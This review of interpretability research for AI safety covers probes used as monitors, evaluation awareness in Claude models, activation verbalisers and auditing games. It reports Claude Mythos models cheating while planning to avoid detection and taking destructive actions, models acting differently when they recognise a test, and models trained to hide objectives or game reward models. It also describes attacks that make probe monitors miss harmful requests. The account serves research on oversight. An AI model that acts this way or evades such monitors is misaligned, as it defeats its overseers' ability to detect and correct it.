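Companies also use probes to monitor finished models, and training a model against a probe can make the probe less accurate. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, warned in 2022 that "optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability". Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Most Forbidden Technique* (2025) turned this warning into a rule that developers may train on a model's final output, but never on how the model produced it or on the tools they use to find out. Mowshowitz argues that developers need those tools to discover when a model is misbehaving.

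The argument against training on internal representations is similar to the reason for keeping exam questions out of lessons. Developers who train a model only on its behaviour can use its internals as an independent check on whether a bad behaviour has really gone, but they lose that check if they train on the internals too.

Byrnes (2026), in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, agrees with the prohibition for language models but argues for an exception. People can feel distress just from believing that a distant friend is suffering, which Byrnes takes as evidence that the brain's reward system responds to beliefs. In Byrnes's account, this reward changes what a person wants without directly rewriting the beliefs it responds to. An AI system with a similar separation might avoid the most obvious way that training makes the detector unreliable. Byrnes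 later added that the separation gives less protection than the essay first stated, and considers the idea worth studying but unproven.

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects to the prohibition more broadly. In *It is reasonable to research how to use model internals in training* (2026), he points out that all training pushes a model towards an imperfect measure of what its developers want. Experiments are needed to show whether internals are a worse measure than behaviour. Internals might also capture things that behaviour can't, such as whether a model acted well only because it recognised that it was in training.

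Nanda also argues that a penalty doesn't have to withstand unlimited optimization pressure. Training tends to find the easiest way to lower the loss, so if the model has an acceptable way to do the task, the penalty only has to make the unacceptable way harder than the acceptable one. The number puzzle fits this description.

Commenters on the essay replied that companies will adopt any technique that seems to work unless someone proves it harmful, which puts the burden of proof in the wrong place. Nanda answered that outside researchers could easily demonstrate such harm, and that nobody has yet settled whether interpretability is reliable enough to serve as the independent check.

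They also disagreed about using a probe's score only as a reward. Nanda was less worried about this than about sending gradients through the probe, while one commenter expected it to damage more probes. Fel and colleagues later tested the question. The table gives the accuracy of the original probe before and after training, and of a new linear probe fitted to the trained model. In both rows 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, though the two experiments use different measures of accuracy.

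| Concept | Original probe, before | Original probe, after use as a reward | Original probe, after gradients | New probe, after gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening the forbidden file | 0.98 | 0.87–0.90 | 0.57 | 0.97–0.98 |
| Harmful answers | 0.87 | 0.84–0.86 | 0.58–0.64 | 0.84–0.86 |

These results support Nanda's expectation. The original probe lost much more accuracy when gradients passed through it, and a new probe recovered nearly all of that accuracy. In the sycophancy experiment, the original direction's accuracy fell from 0.981 to 0.931, while a new probe was perfect throughout. But refitting sometimes failed in the bird experiment, where some of the most accurate penalties on the last layer left even a new, more complex probe unable to detect the background.

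Nanda also worried that repeatedly retraining the probe during training might leave a model that no probe can read. In the experiment on harmful answers, the original probe lost about as much accuracy whether or not the researchers kept refitting the probe they trained against, and a new probe still worked. That comparison lasted only 50 updates. After 400 updates with gradients through the probe, one model's original probe scored 0.30, meaning it usually rated safe answers as more harmful than harmful ones. New probes still scored between 0.83 and 0.87.

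Refitting the probe takes fresh labelled examples, and a developer who skips this step and keeps using the old probe could mistake its low scores for good behaviour. Fel and colleagues also warn that longer training can degrade the original detector even when the scoring model is frozen, and they leave open whether their results hold for the largest models. Goodfire, which has a commercial interest in these methods, produced most of this evidence, so tests by outside researchers on longer training runs would be especially useful.

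## Reading internals before release and during use

Before releasing a model, developers put it in invented situations where it could lie, sabotage work or help with a crime, and count how often it does. The count is useful only if the model would behave the same way with real users. A model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. Developers call this recognition "evaluation awareness". Sometimes the model writes that it seems to be in a test, and developers can count those cases by reading its output. It may also recognise a test without mentioning it, which black-box methods can easily miss.

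White-box methods let engineers look for this unspoken recognition and suppress it to estimate how much it affects the results. After release, they can also use a model's internals to watch for misuse.

### How Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5

In 2025, Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 100 invented scenarios that tempted it to do something unethical. In one, the model could delete evidence of its own misconduct during a maintenance window when the system would not log its actions. An older model, Claude Sonnet 4, took a misaligned action in about 11 per cent of the scenarios, while Sonnet 4.5 took none, according to Anthropic's safety report, the *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*. But Sonnet 4.5 remarked more than 80 per cent of the time that the scenario looked like a test. Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research, which tested the model independently, could not rule out that this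 awareness partly explained the model's low rates of deception.

To see what training had changed inside the model, Anthropic's researchers first trained a sparse autoencoder on its middle layer and compared an early version from after pre-training with the finished model. On the tests for misalignment, several features for fake or fictional content were among the ten that had strengthened most. For the 100 scenarios, they measured features only while the model read the prompt, so its own remarks about testing could not have caused the increase. Features for harmful AI characters had weakened, which suggests some of the improvement in behaviour was genuine.

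The researchers also exaggerated the difference between Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4. Before choosing each token, a model gives every candidate a raw score, and the researchers calculated

amplified score = new score + α × (new score − old score)

If Sonnet 4 gives the word "test" a score of 1 and Sonnet 4.5 gives it 2, an α of 1 raises the score to 3. Replies generated from the amplified scores mentioned testing more often, including in a scenario where Sonnet 4.5 had not mentioned it. Sonnet 4.5 may therefore have recognised some tests without saying so.

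To learn whether the recognition affected behaviour, the researchers collected 14 directions that might represent it. Ten were sparse autoencoder features. Four of these came from the comparison of versions, and the other six included features for fantasy and for living in a simulation. The remaining four came from pairs of short prompts. For example, they took the activation at the end of "The following is a fictional scenario" and subtracted the one at the end of "The following is a real scenario".

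They then reran the 100 scenarios, subtracting one direction at a time from the activations at every token. They chose the strength of the subtraction by trial and error, looking for the largest effect that left the model coherent, and excluded garbled replies.

Sonnet 4.5 mentioned testing less often whichever direction the researchers subtracted. Its rate of misaligned actions stayed at zero for some directions and rose to between 1 and 5 per cent for most of the others, with a maximum of 8 to 9 per cent. As a control, they subtracted ten random autoencoder features. This reduced mentions of testing by a smaller amount, and the model took no misaligned actions.

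Google DeepMind summarises the experiment as a rise in misaligned replies from 0 to roughly 8 per cent. Both figures match the system card, but the 8 per cent is the highest result from 14 directions on one set of scenarios. Eight misaligned replies out of 100 could reflect a true rate from about 3.5 to 15 per cent, and choosing the highest of 14 results tends to exaggerate the effect. Google DeepMind also describes the model as deliberately choosing the most ethical action to pass the test. Anthropic found no evidence that the model was trying to fool its testers, and suspects that recognising a test may simply remind it of its ethical principles.

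The effect also varied between tests:

| Test | Replies mentioning a test | Misaligned actions, unmodified | Misaligned actions, with a direction subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 100 tempting scenarios | Over 80% | 0 | 0 to 9% |
| Sabotaging research (50 prompts) | 100% | 0 | Up to a few per cent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0 | 0 |

Sonnet 4 took misaligned actions in more than 40 per cent of the sabotage scenarios, so evaluation awareness seems to explain little of the improvement there. The 100 tempting scenarios closely resembled ones Anthropic had used in training, which may be one reason the model recognised them so often.

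The most useful comparison for the release decision was with models already in use. The ordinary tests had made Sonnet 4.5 look somewhat safer than it was, but even with the most effective direction subtracted, it measured no worse than Sonnet 4 or Claude Opus 4.1. This conclusion depends on how well the subtraction suppressed the model's recognition of the tests. If the model still partly recognised them, its true rate of misbehaviour could be higher than 9 per cent.

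### Whether the suppression caused the misbehaviour

The true rate could also be lower, because subtracting a direction may itself damage the model. According to Google DeepMind, a core difficulty of such experiments is showing that a change in behaviour comes from evaluation awareness and not from side effects.

The random features are good evidence that Sonnet 4.5 doesn't misbehave in response to just any disturbance. They matched the ten autoencoder features in size, but the four directions from pairs of prompts varied in size, so the control is weaker for those. The financial crime tests also support this conclusion, because the model still behaved well in them with the directions subtracted.

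A direction could represent both recognising a test and behaving ethically. Anthropic thinks this is unlikely, since the pairs of prompts don't mention good or bad behaviour, but can't rule it out. This overlap seems more likely for one of the features, which responds to fake or suspicious content and makes the model more likely to write words such as "fraud". Subtracting it might make the model less alert to wrongdoing as well as to tests.

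The researchers also subtracted this feature during longer conversations in which another AI model played the user and invented the situation. In one, Sonnet 4.5 trained a program on private user data marked "do not use" after writing that this broke the rules, so in that case, at least, it could still recognise wrongdoing. Most of the misbehaviour was going along with harmful instructions. The strongest effects were much larger than those of random features.

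An example that is harder to interpret comes from a version of the scenario about deleting evidence. The steered model finished its routine work and then deleted the files without writing any reasoning about whether it should. Unmodified models that misbehave in such scenarios usually do write some. Anthropic suggests that the model may have taken every available action without considering the ethics, or that steering may have impaired its reasoning.

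The researchers could avoid side effects by measuring the features without changing them. An early version of the model, which occasionally misbehaved, responded to each of the 100 scenarios ten times. Among replies that didn't mention testing, the four features from the comparison of versions were slightly better than chance at predicting which were misaligned. This fits the idea that recognising a test improves behaviour, but the features explained only a small part of the variation. Anthropic concludes that it also needs more realistic tests, since even a perfect understanding of behaviour in contrived ones would not show how the model behaves in real use.

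### White-box results in later system cards

Anthropic has reported white-box results for many of its later models. It found that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations could largely distinguish tests from real use, though this had so far had only modest effects on behaviour. It also reported that Claude Mythos 5, the model in the hacking incidents described earlier, sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and that the model's internals indicated it was aware of crossing a line while it did so. This would be useful to know before attempting a repair, because training a model to recognise a forbidden action won't help if it already does.

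The newest results concern Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes how Anthropic measured the model's awareness of being tested. An investigator using interpretability tools reviews each test transcript, and a judge scores the evidence from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the internal evidence connects awareness of a test to a specific choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 scored at least 6 on 43 per cent of transcripts, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5, 35 for Mythos 5.1 and 32 for Opus 5.

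The online summary *Evaluation Awareness* reports an earlier measure for Claude Mythos Preview. In about 29 per cent of transcripts, the model privately considered that it might be in a test. That measure counted these thoughts whether or not they were connected to the model's choices, so the two figures don't show a trend.

The system card for Mythos 5.2 gives little or no estimate of how much awareness improved or worsened the model's behavior, as cheema complains. The judge only decides whether a connection looks plausible. An experiment like the one on Sonnet 4.5 would measure the effect directly but would have the same problem with side effects.

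Evaluation awareness doesn't always improve a model's behaviour. Gravity7's *The Evaluative Other* recounts a 2026 finding by Google DeepMind researchers that Gemini did not reliably behave better when it recognised a scenario as artificial. It acted unethically more often when it took the scenario for a puzzle or a hacking exercise, so a test would make it look worse than it is in real use. The 43 per cent figure therefore shows that many test results may be misleading, but not in which direction. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

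### Probes as monitors

After release, a developer can run a probe on every conversation to look for, say, requests for help with a cyberattack. When the probe's score is high enough, the system can block the reply, alert a person or pass the conversation to a more thorough checker.

Probes are attractive mainly because they need little computation. The model has already computed its activations, so a linear probe on a layer with 4,096 values adds only 4,096 multiplications per token. A separate language model with eight billion weights would need about eight billion multiplications to read the same token, roughly two million times as many. In 2025, Alex McKenzie and colleagues trained probes to recognise high-stakes conversations, and the probes did about as well as medium-sized language models with about a millionth of the computation. However, a probe works only with the model whose activations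 it was trained on, so engineers have to retrain it, or at least check it, for each new version, whereas they can keep using a monitor that reads text.

Many systems use both. In January 2026, Anthropic described a system that screens all conversations with classifiers that need little computation, including linear probes, and passes only suspicious conversations to classifiers that need more. The system needed a fortieth of the computation of the company's earlier design and refused 0.05 per cent of real traffic.

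The engineer also has to choose the score at which a probe raises an alarm. In the earlier example about complaints, the threshold was midway between the two averages. That is sensible if complaints and other messages are about equally common and both kinds of mistake matter equally, but neither condition holds for cyberattacks.

Suppose a service handles a million conversations a day and 100 of them are harmful. With a low threshold, the probe catches 90 per cent of the harmful conversations and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the harmless ones. It flags 90 harmful conversations and 9,999 harmless ones, so fewer than one flag in a hundred is correct. With a higher threshold, it catches 70 per cent of the harmful conversations and wrongly flags 0.05 per cent of the harmless ones.

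The engineer could instead keep the low threshold and have a language model check everything the probe flags. If this second model confirms 90 per cent of the harmful conversations and 1 per cent of the harmless ones, the results compare as follows:

| Monitor | Harmful conversations flagged | Harmless conversations flagged | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, low threshold | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
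| Probe, high threshold | 70 | 500 | 12% |
| Probe, low threshold, then language model | 81 | 100 | 45% |

The combination uses little compute because the language model reads only about 1 per cent of the traffic. The language model may well do worse in practice, because it could also wrongly flag a harmless conversation that the probe wrongly flagged, such as a security lecturer's question about malware.

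Engineers need a lot of real traffic to choose the threshold. At a false-alarm rate of 0.05 per cent, a test set of 1,000 harmless conversations would produce half a false alarm on average, which is too few to distinguish that rate from one several times higher.

### How probes fail on new kinds of input

A probe gives a score for every token, and the engineer has to combine these scores into one decision. Suppose 50 tokens in a conversation are about an attack and score 1 each, while all the others score 0. The average score is 0.5 if the conversation is 100 tokens long but only 0.005 if it is 10,000 tokens long, so averaging may cause the probe to miss the attack in the longer conversation.

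Using the highest score instead of the average prevents this dilution but makes false alarms more likely in long conversations. If one harmless token in 100,000 crosses the threshold, a harmless conversation of 10,000 tokens has about a 10 per cent chance of being flagged, assuming the errors are unrelated.

Google DeepMind encountered this problem when it developed probes to detect the use of Gemini for cyberattacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), János Kramár, Joshua Engels and colleagues found that existing designs coped badly with the change from short inputs to long ones. A new design that relies on the highest-scoring tokens handled length better. The probes also needed more varied training data to work on other new kinds of input, such as multi-turn conversations and prompts written to get round safety training. Pairing probes with a language model, as in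 the example above, gave the best balance of accuracy and cost. Google DeepMind used these results to guide its work on the probes it put into public versions of Gemini.

A probe that is easy to understand isn't necessarily more reliable. In Google DeepMind's experiments, probes built from a few sparse autoencoder features mostly did not work better on unfamiliar inputs. The company had predicted that they would, because people could see what these probes responded to.

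Attackers can also search for inputs that a probe will miss. In 2024, Luke Bailey and colleagues showed that optimised prompts could often cut a probe's detection rate for harmful requests from 100 per cent to zero, while the model still complied 90 per cent of the time. Their attacks used gradients computed through the model and the probe, so they required access to the weights of both.

### Activation verbalisers in an audit

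Unlike probes, activation verbalisers can reveal something nobody thought to look for, which makes them especially useful in an audit before release.

Adam Karvonen and colleagues described one kind, activation oracles, in December 2025. An oracle is a language model that takes as input activations from the model under study and a question in ordinary language. The researchers trained oracles on tasks with known answers, including classification and predicting the text around the token an activation came from. They then tested whether the oracles could find information, such as invented biographical facts, that a model had learned in fine-tuning and that did not appear in the prompt. The best oracles matched or beat earlier white-box methods on all four main tests, and beat every other method on three.

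Natural language autoencoders don't need known answers, because they learn by rebuilding each activation from its description. Anthropic used them before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes replied to English questions in other languages. Anthropic says the descriptions helped researchers find the training data responsible. When Claude Mythos Preview cheated on a training task, the descriptions indicated that it was thinking about how to avoid detection.

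The autoencoders also indicated how often Opus 4.6 recognised tests without mentioning it. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* (Dubach, 2026) reports that this happened on 26 per cent of problems from a coding benchmark but in fewer than 1 per cent of real conversations. A summary by Noqta puts the rate at about 16 per cent for tests in which the model could have done something destructive while coding.

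The real conversations are a valuable control because they show that the tool doesn't report a test everywhere. But they differ from a coding benchmark in many ways, so comparing the benchmark with real coding work would show more clearly whether the tool was responding to a belief about tests or to how benchmark problems are written.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their findings from the Opus 4.6 audit with other interpretability tools and by varying the prompts. They also gave autoencoders to AI agents that had to find the hidden motive of a deliberately misaligned model. The agents did better with the autoencoders than without them, and could succeed even without seeing the model's training data. Noqta reports that they succeeded 12 to 15 per cent of the time, compared with less than 3 per cent for other methods, so an agent's failure to find a hidden motive is poor evidence that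 a model has none.

### When the description reflects the reader's knowledge

A verbaliser is itself a language model, so its output can reflect its own training as well as the activation it describes. If an activation encodes the Eiffel Tower, the verbaliser may write "Paris" because it learned where the tower is, even if the model under study didn't. In 2025, Millicent Li and colleagues found that this happened often with several verbalisation methods. They also found that a language model could do well on the usual tests of these methods without access to the activations, because it could infer the answers from the input text.

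The same mistake could affect measurements of evaluation awareness. Suppose an activation encodes a prompt about an AI system, a secret file and a convenient gap in the logs. The verbaliser may infer from these details that the prompt is a typical safety test and write that the model suspects one, even though the model has made no such connection. Accurate reconstruction of the activation wouldn't expose the error, because the phrase "suspects a test" could efficiently convey those details to the second half of the autoencoder.

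If the verbaliser starts as a copy of the model under study, the two are less likely to differ greatly in knowledge, but the verbaliser can still draw a conclusion that the model did not draw on that occasion. Engineers can check by steering, as Anthropic did with Sonnet 4.5. If subtracting a direction that represents being tested removes the suspicion of a test from the description but doesn't change the model's behaviour, the model may not have been using that suspicion. Engineers can also compare descriptions from several tokens and layers. Dubach notes that the text depends on the layer examined, and recommends confirming even repeated themes by other means. The descriptions read like an inner monologue partly because the autoencoder picked up this style from the text used to start its training, so the style is not evidence that the model thinks in sentences.

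Lindsey wrote in December 2026 that Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but that these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Such a monitor can still be worth running if it catches cases that others miss. Suppose one monitor reads the model's text and misses 20 per cent of harmful actions, and another reads its internals and misses 50 per cent. If their mistakes are unrelated, only 10 per cent of harmful actions escape both. If the second catches only actions that the first also catches, 20 per cent still escape and the second only adds false alarms.

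## Whether the tools help engineers find and fix faults

Like monitors, tools for finding and fixing faults are useful only if they add something to simpler methods. An engineer without them can still read a model's outputs, change the prompt, clean the data or fine-tune the model. To measure what the tools add, researchers have planted faults in models to see who finds them, and compared the tools with simpler methods on the same task. A few have asked engineers what they use.

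### What practitioners use and what they lack

In 2020, Umang Bhatt and colleagues interviewed roughly 50 people at around 30 organisations about how they used explanations of machine learning models. The main users were engineers, who wanted the explanations for debugging. Most of the explanations never reached the people affected by a model's decisions.

Engineers don't always read the tools' output correctly, though. Also in 2020, Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues observed 11 data scientists using tools that chart how much each input, such as a person's age, contributes to a prediction. They then surveyed 197 data scientists. Participants often trusted the charts too much or misused them, and few could accurately describe what the charts showed.

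Zohra and Johnson (2025) looked at more recent practice in *An Investigation into Maintenance Support for Neural Networks*. Their sign-up survey drew 228 responses, and 172 passed a check for inattentive answers. They had interviewed only four people when they published their preliminary findings. All four were academic researchers, and one had also debugged networks in industry, so the study can identify possible problems but can't show how common they are.

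The interviewees blamed many failures on badly formatted or inconsistent input data, and often checked by hand that lists of numbers had the right dimensions. They used print statements, their own scripts and commercial services that plot training curves. One interviewee found that a model was poor at recognising names from a particular ethnic group, so they collected more such names and retrained it. A survey respondent had logged the smallest and largest values in each layer to find exploding values in the middle of a network.

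According to Zohra and Johnson, existing tools show that something is wrong but often don't help engineers understand why. One interviewee wanted a tool that would suggest a remedy, such as a lower learning rate, when test loss rises. Another complained that tutorials teach people to build models but "none explain what might go wrong and how to debug it". They were sceptical of a single tool that would test, debug and repair a network automatically, because it would have to make too many assumptions about the data.

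### Planted faults in image classifiers

Interviews can't show whether a tool identifies the true cause of a fault, because the cause is usually unknown. Researchers therefore test tools on faults they have planted themselves.

In 2020, Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested whether feature attribution helps people find faults in image classifiers. These methods highlight the pixels a classifier supposedly relied on. The highlights could reveal that a classifier was using the background instead of the object, but they couldn't reveal mislabelled training images. When asked to judge whether a classifier was fit for use, participants relied mainly on its predictions and failed to identify defective models from the highlights.

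In a second study, in 2022, the same group tested whether explanations expose a shortcut that the user doesn't already suspect. The explanations mostly didn't, especially when the shortcut was hard to see, such as a slight blur in the background. Feature attribution also sometimes suggested that a model depended on a shortcut when it did not. These methods are therefore safer for checking a suspected fault than for searching for unknown ones, and even to check a suspected fault, an engineer needs a model without it for comparison.

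In 2023, Stephen Casper and colleagues created a benchmark for finding planted faults. They implanted triggers in a classifier so that it gave any image containing a certain patch, style or object a label they had chosen. *Practical Diagnostic Tools for Deep Neural Networks* (2024), Casper's thesis, includes this work and reports a test of 16 feature attribution methods on images that contained the triggers. Most located the triggers no better than an edge detector, a simple program that marks outlines in an image without using the network.

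Feature attribution also needs an image that sets off the fault, which an engineer looking for an unknown trigger won't have. Other methods generate new images that strongly activate the network, and people then try to recognise the trigger in them. These methods did better, and two of the best used the network's internal representations to build the images. But whichever method they used, people picked the right trigger from eight options at most half the time, compared with one time in eight by guessing.

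### An auditing game with a hidden objective

In a larger test at Anthropic in 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to pursue the hidden objective of exploiting known biases in the programs that score replies during reinforcement learning. For example, the model added chocolate to recipes where it didn't belong because it had learned that the scoring program rewarded this. The researchers also trained it not to admit the objective. Four teams who knew only that something was wrong then had three days to find out what.

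The three teams that had the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only exchange text with the model, failed. Some of the successful teams used a sparse autoencoder, whose features pointed them towards the scoring programs.

This is probably the best-known evidence that white-box access makes a difference, but the successful teams also had the training data, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two. When the researchers later compared the autoencoder with an ordinary search of text by meaning, the search was a good baseline. Only one team worked without the weights and data, so its failure may also have been partly due to skill or luck.

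### Replacing the auditors with AI agents

A team of people can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used an AI agent instead, so they could repeat the game 16 times for each model and tool. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests, and not to confess to it. The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model and usually had one other tool. It succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right.

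The agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs with chat alone and in 58.0 per cent with the most useful tool, which was black-box. That tool had another language model write many varied openings, which the model under investigation continued as plain text, outside its usual chat format. The second- and third-best tools were also black-box and used a helper model to generate inputs.

The value of white-box tools depended on how the researchers had trained the model. On the easiest models, which had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, five white-box tools raised the success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on average. The tools made little difference on models that had learned from example conversations, and they lowered the success rate by three or four percentage points on models trained more strictly not to confess.

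White-box tools helped the agent solve some cases that it didn't solve by chatting alone. On one model that opposed AI regulation, the agent succeeded once in 16 runs without extra tools and eight times with a sparse autoencoder, which showed features for AI governance and criticism of government. It succeeded 14 times with an activation oracle, a verbaliser that answers questions about activations. But it succeeded 15 times with each of two black-box tools, so it didn't need access to the internals to find this behaviour.

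Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool could reveal the right evidence without helping the agent. One model cheated at programming by writing code that worked only for the test cases. The autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. In other runs, steering a model towards honesty gave the agent false leads. The model often admitted to misbehaviour it didn't have, and the agent's success rate fell to 22.3 per cent. A more capable agent might use the same evidence better, so these results depend on the agent as well as the tools.

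### When a model gives no explanation or a false one

An engineer can ask a model to explain its behaviour if it will answer truthfully. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, tested whether white-box tools help when a model gives a false explanation or none. They trained 720 copies of Gemma 2 2B to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten listed properties. Each copy followed a hidden rule that used one to four of the properties. A third of the copies also learned to explain their rule truthfully, another third learned to give a confident explanation that cited the wrong properties, and the rest learned no explanation.

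An AI agent saw ten of a model's decisions, sometimes with the output of one tool, and had to predict the model's other decisions. The table gives the agent's accuracy.

| Added to the ten decisions | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
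| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |

Relevance patching uses gradients to estimate how much each property influenced the decision. The logit lens treats an activation from an earlier layer as if it came from the last layer and shows which words the model would predict from it. Of the white-box methods, only those that relied directly on gradients consistently beat having no tool. Their advantage was larger when Zhong and colleagues scored only whether the agent had identified the right properties. On a scale of 0 to 100, relevance patching raised the agent's score from 61.6 to 78.4 for models that gave no explanation. The agent often identified which properties mattered but not the exact thresholds, such as how much mileage was too much.

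The reason is that a model can contain information without using it. Whether a property belonged to the rule accounted for more than half of the variation in the relevance patching scores, but about 2 per cent of the variation in the logit lens scores, which depended mostly on which property it was. The logit lens therefore showed that the model had registered the car's colour but gave little indication of whether colour affected the decision.

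A coding agent then spent about 25 hours and $600 trying to improve on these results. After 78 experiments, its best method was only one or two points more accurate than relevance patching, so better engineering of the existing tools may not be enough.

### Whether planted faults resemble real ones

All these tests rest on the assumption that a planted fault looks the same inside a network as one that arises in ordinary training. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, found that a test's result can depend on how the fault was planted. They used seven training methods to give each of 61 small models one of three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often, then tried to detect the quirks with four white-box tools.

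Detection rates still varied widely, and no training method consistently produced the quirks that were easiest to detect. The most realistic method, which built the quirk into the model's original preference training instead of adding it afterwards, often produced the hardest models to read. Quirks were usually harder still to detect when they were passed on by training a second model on the first one's replies. Tests that plant faults by brief, narrow fine-tuning may therefore make white-box tools look better than they are. This fits the earlier finding that such training leaves readable traces in a model's activations.

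Crude training can also make the tools look worse. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, examined 80 of the Pando models and found that training had reduced their general chat quality to 86 per cent of the original model's. When the researchers retrained the models on the same rules with a gentler method, the logit lens improved most on those whose general abilities had recovered most. Part of the logit lens's poor result in *Pando* may therefore come from the damage done by training. However, this evidence is a correlation, and it explained only about a quarter of the variation in the improvement.

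The most direct test of the tools uses faults that nobody planted. For *Would this change your answer?* (2026), Karvonen, Ong and colleagues collected thousands of unexpected behaviours from language models responding mostly to real users' prompts. In one case, Gemma 3 27B said that a short JavaScript function with parameters called `max` and `min` returned numbers from 2 to 9, when the correct range was 2 to 11. It made this mistake in 26 of 30 replies, but in one of 30 after the researchers renamed the parameters `a` and `b`.

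They then gave an AI agent the original conversation and a proposed edit to the prompt, and asked whether the edit would change the behaviour. The agent could use a sparse autoencoder, an activation oracle or a natural language autoencoder. None of them made its predictions more accurate than reading the conversation alone. Switching the agent to another company's model didn't help, and neither did having Claude Fable 5 spend a night optimising how the agent used each tool.

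Karvonen and colleagues suggest that a planted quirk stands out because it adds something unrelated to the prompt to the model's activations. For instance, a model trained to keep a secret word may represent that word while discussing something else. In an ordinary fault, the cause is already in the prompt, and the engineer needs to know which part mattered. The tools usually mentioned both the relevant part and the behaviour, but the natural language autoencoder explicitly connected the two for only 0.6 per cent of the edits that had an effect.

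The test excluded steering and activation patching, which intervene in the model, because an agent that could intervene would be close to running the experiment it was supposed to predict. The test also covered only faults that an engineer can explain by editing the prompt. A full investigation by editing prompts cost about $1 to $2, so engineers have little reason to start with the activations for these faults. The result is less informative about questions that editing the prompt can't clearly answer, such as whether a model suspected it was being tested but didn't say so.

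### Steering against prompting and fine-tuning

Finding a fault is only half the job, and the tools for changing behaviour have simpler competitors too. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared steering with prompting and fine-tuning on two Gemma 2 models. They used up to 500 concepts for each of four layers. The task was to make the model work a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into its answer to an unrelated instruction. A language model gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency, and the researchers combined the three scores with a harmonic mean:

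overall score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

An answer that scores 2, 2 and 1 gets 3 / (½ + ½ + 1) = 1.5. If any score is 0, the overall score is 0, so a method can't score well by repeating "Golden Gate Bridge" without answering the question.

They also tested whether each method could detect a concept in text. In the detection column, 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Method | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection |
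|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | 0.615 | not tested |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both tasks | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen using labelled examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |
| Counting words | not applicable | 0.914 |

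Prompting was clearly the best way to steer, and its lead was greater on the larger model. The linear probe was among the best methods for detecting concepts but among the worst for steering, another sign that a direction useful for detecting a concept may not control it. Likewise, using labelled examples to choose autoencoder features greatly improved detection but not steering. Counting words detected concepts nearly as well as any method that read activations, so the detection task was probably too easy to show what those methods can do.

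AxBench may be unfair to the autoencoder because it relied on automatic descriptions of what each feature means, which Wu and colleagues acknowledge are often shallow. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) instead labelled features by matching them with the tags people had put on forum posts, and kept the 50 best matches from features that also affected the output. Steering with these features came close to LoRA but still trailed prompting. An engineer repairing a particular fault needs a feature relevant to that fault, which may not be among those 50, so the result is better evidence of what good features can do than of what an engineer should expect.

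Steering methods have also improved. Prompting scored highest in *AxBench*, but *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) describes a method that imitates a prompt's effect on the activations. This method beat prompting in both AxBench settings tested. It did so by including the concept more reliably, though on the smaller model its answers were noticeably less relevant to the instruction. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) points out that AxBench checks for side effects only through instruction following and fluency. A method that made a model less truthful could still get a high score.

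Adding a concept to an answer is also an unusual repair. Engineers more often want to stop a behaviour, and they usually consider steering because a prompt has already failed, as it did when the model kept using regular expressions despite an instruction not to. The AxBench results are a good reason to try a prompt first, but they can't show what works after prompting has failed.

### Where sparse autoencoders failed and where they helped

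Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. In a test by Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues there, autoencoders did worse than ordinary linear probes at detecting harmful intent in unfamiliar user prompts. The probes also took little compute to run. Google DeepMind reports similarly poor results when using autoencoders for unlearning, which means removing particular knowledge from a model.

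A separate group tested probes built on autoencoder features under conditions that might favour autoencoders, such as very few training examples, wrong labels or a large imbalance between classes. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the group's summary, reports that these probes still did not consistently beat the baselines. It also warns that newer autoencoders reconstruct activations more accurately but are not necessarily more useful. Google DeepMind had mistakenly judged its progress by reconstruction error when nobody knew how small the error had to be for any practical task.

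Some earlier successes looked less impressive once researchers tried a simpler method. In 2024, Marks and colleagues used autoencoder features to stop a classifier from relying on gender when it guessed people's professions from their biographies. Researchers later found that deleting the gendered words from the biographies also worked well.

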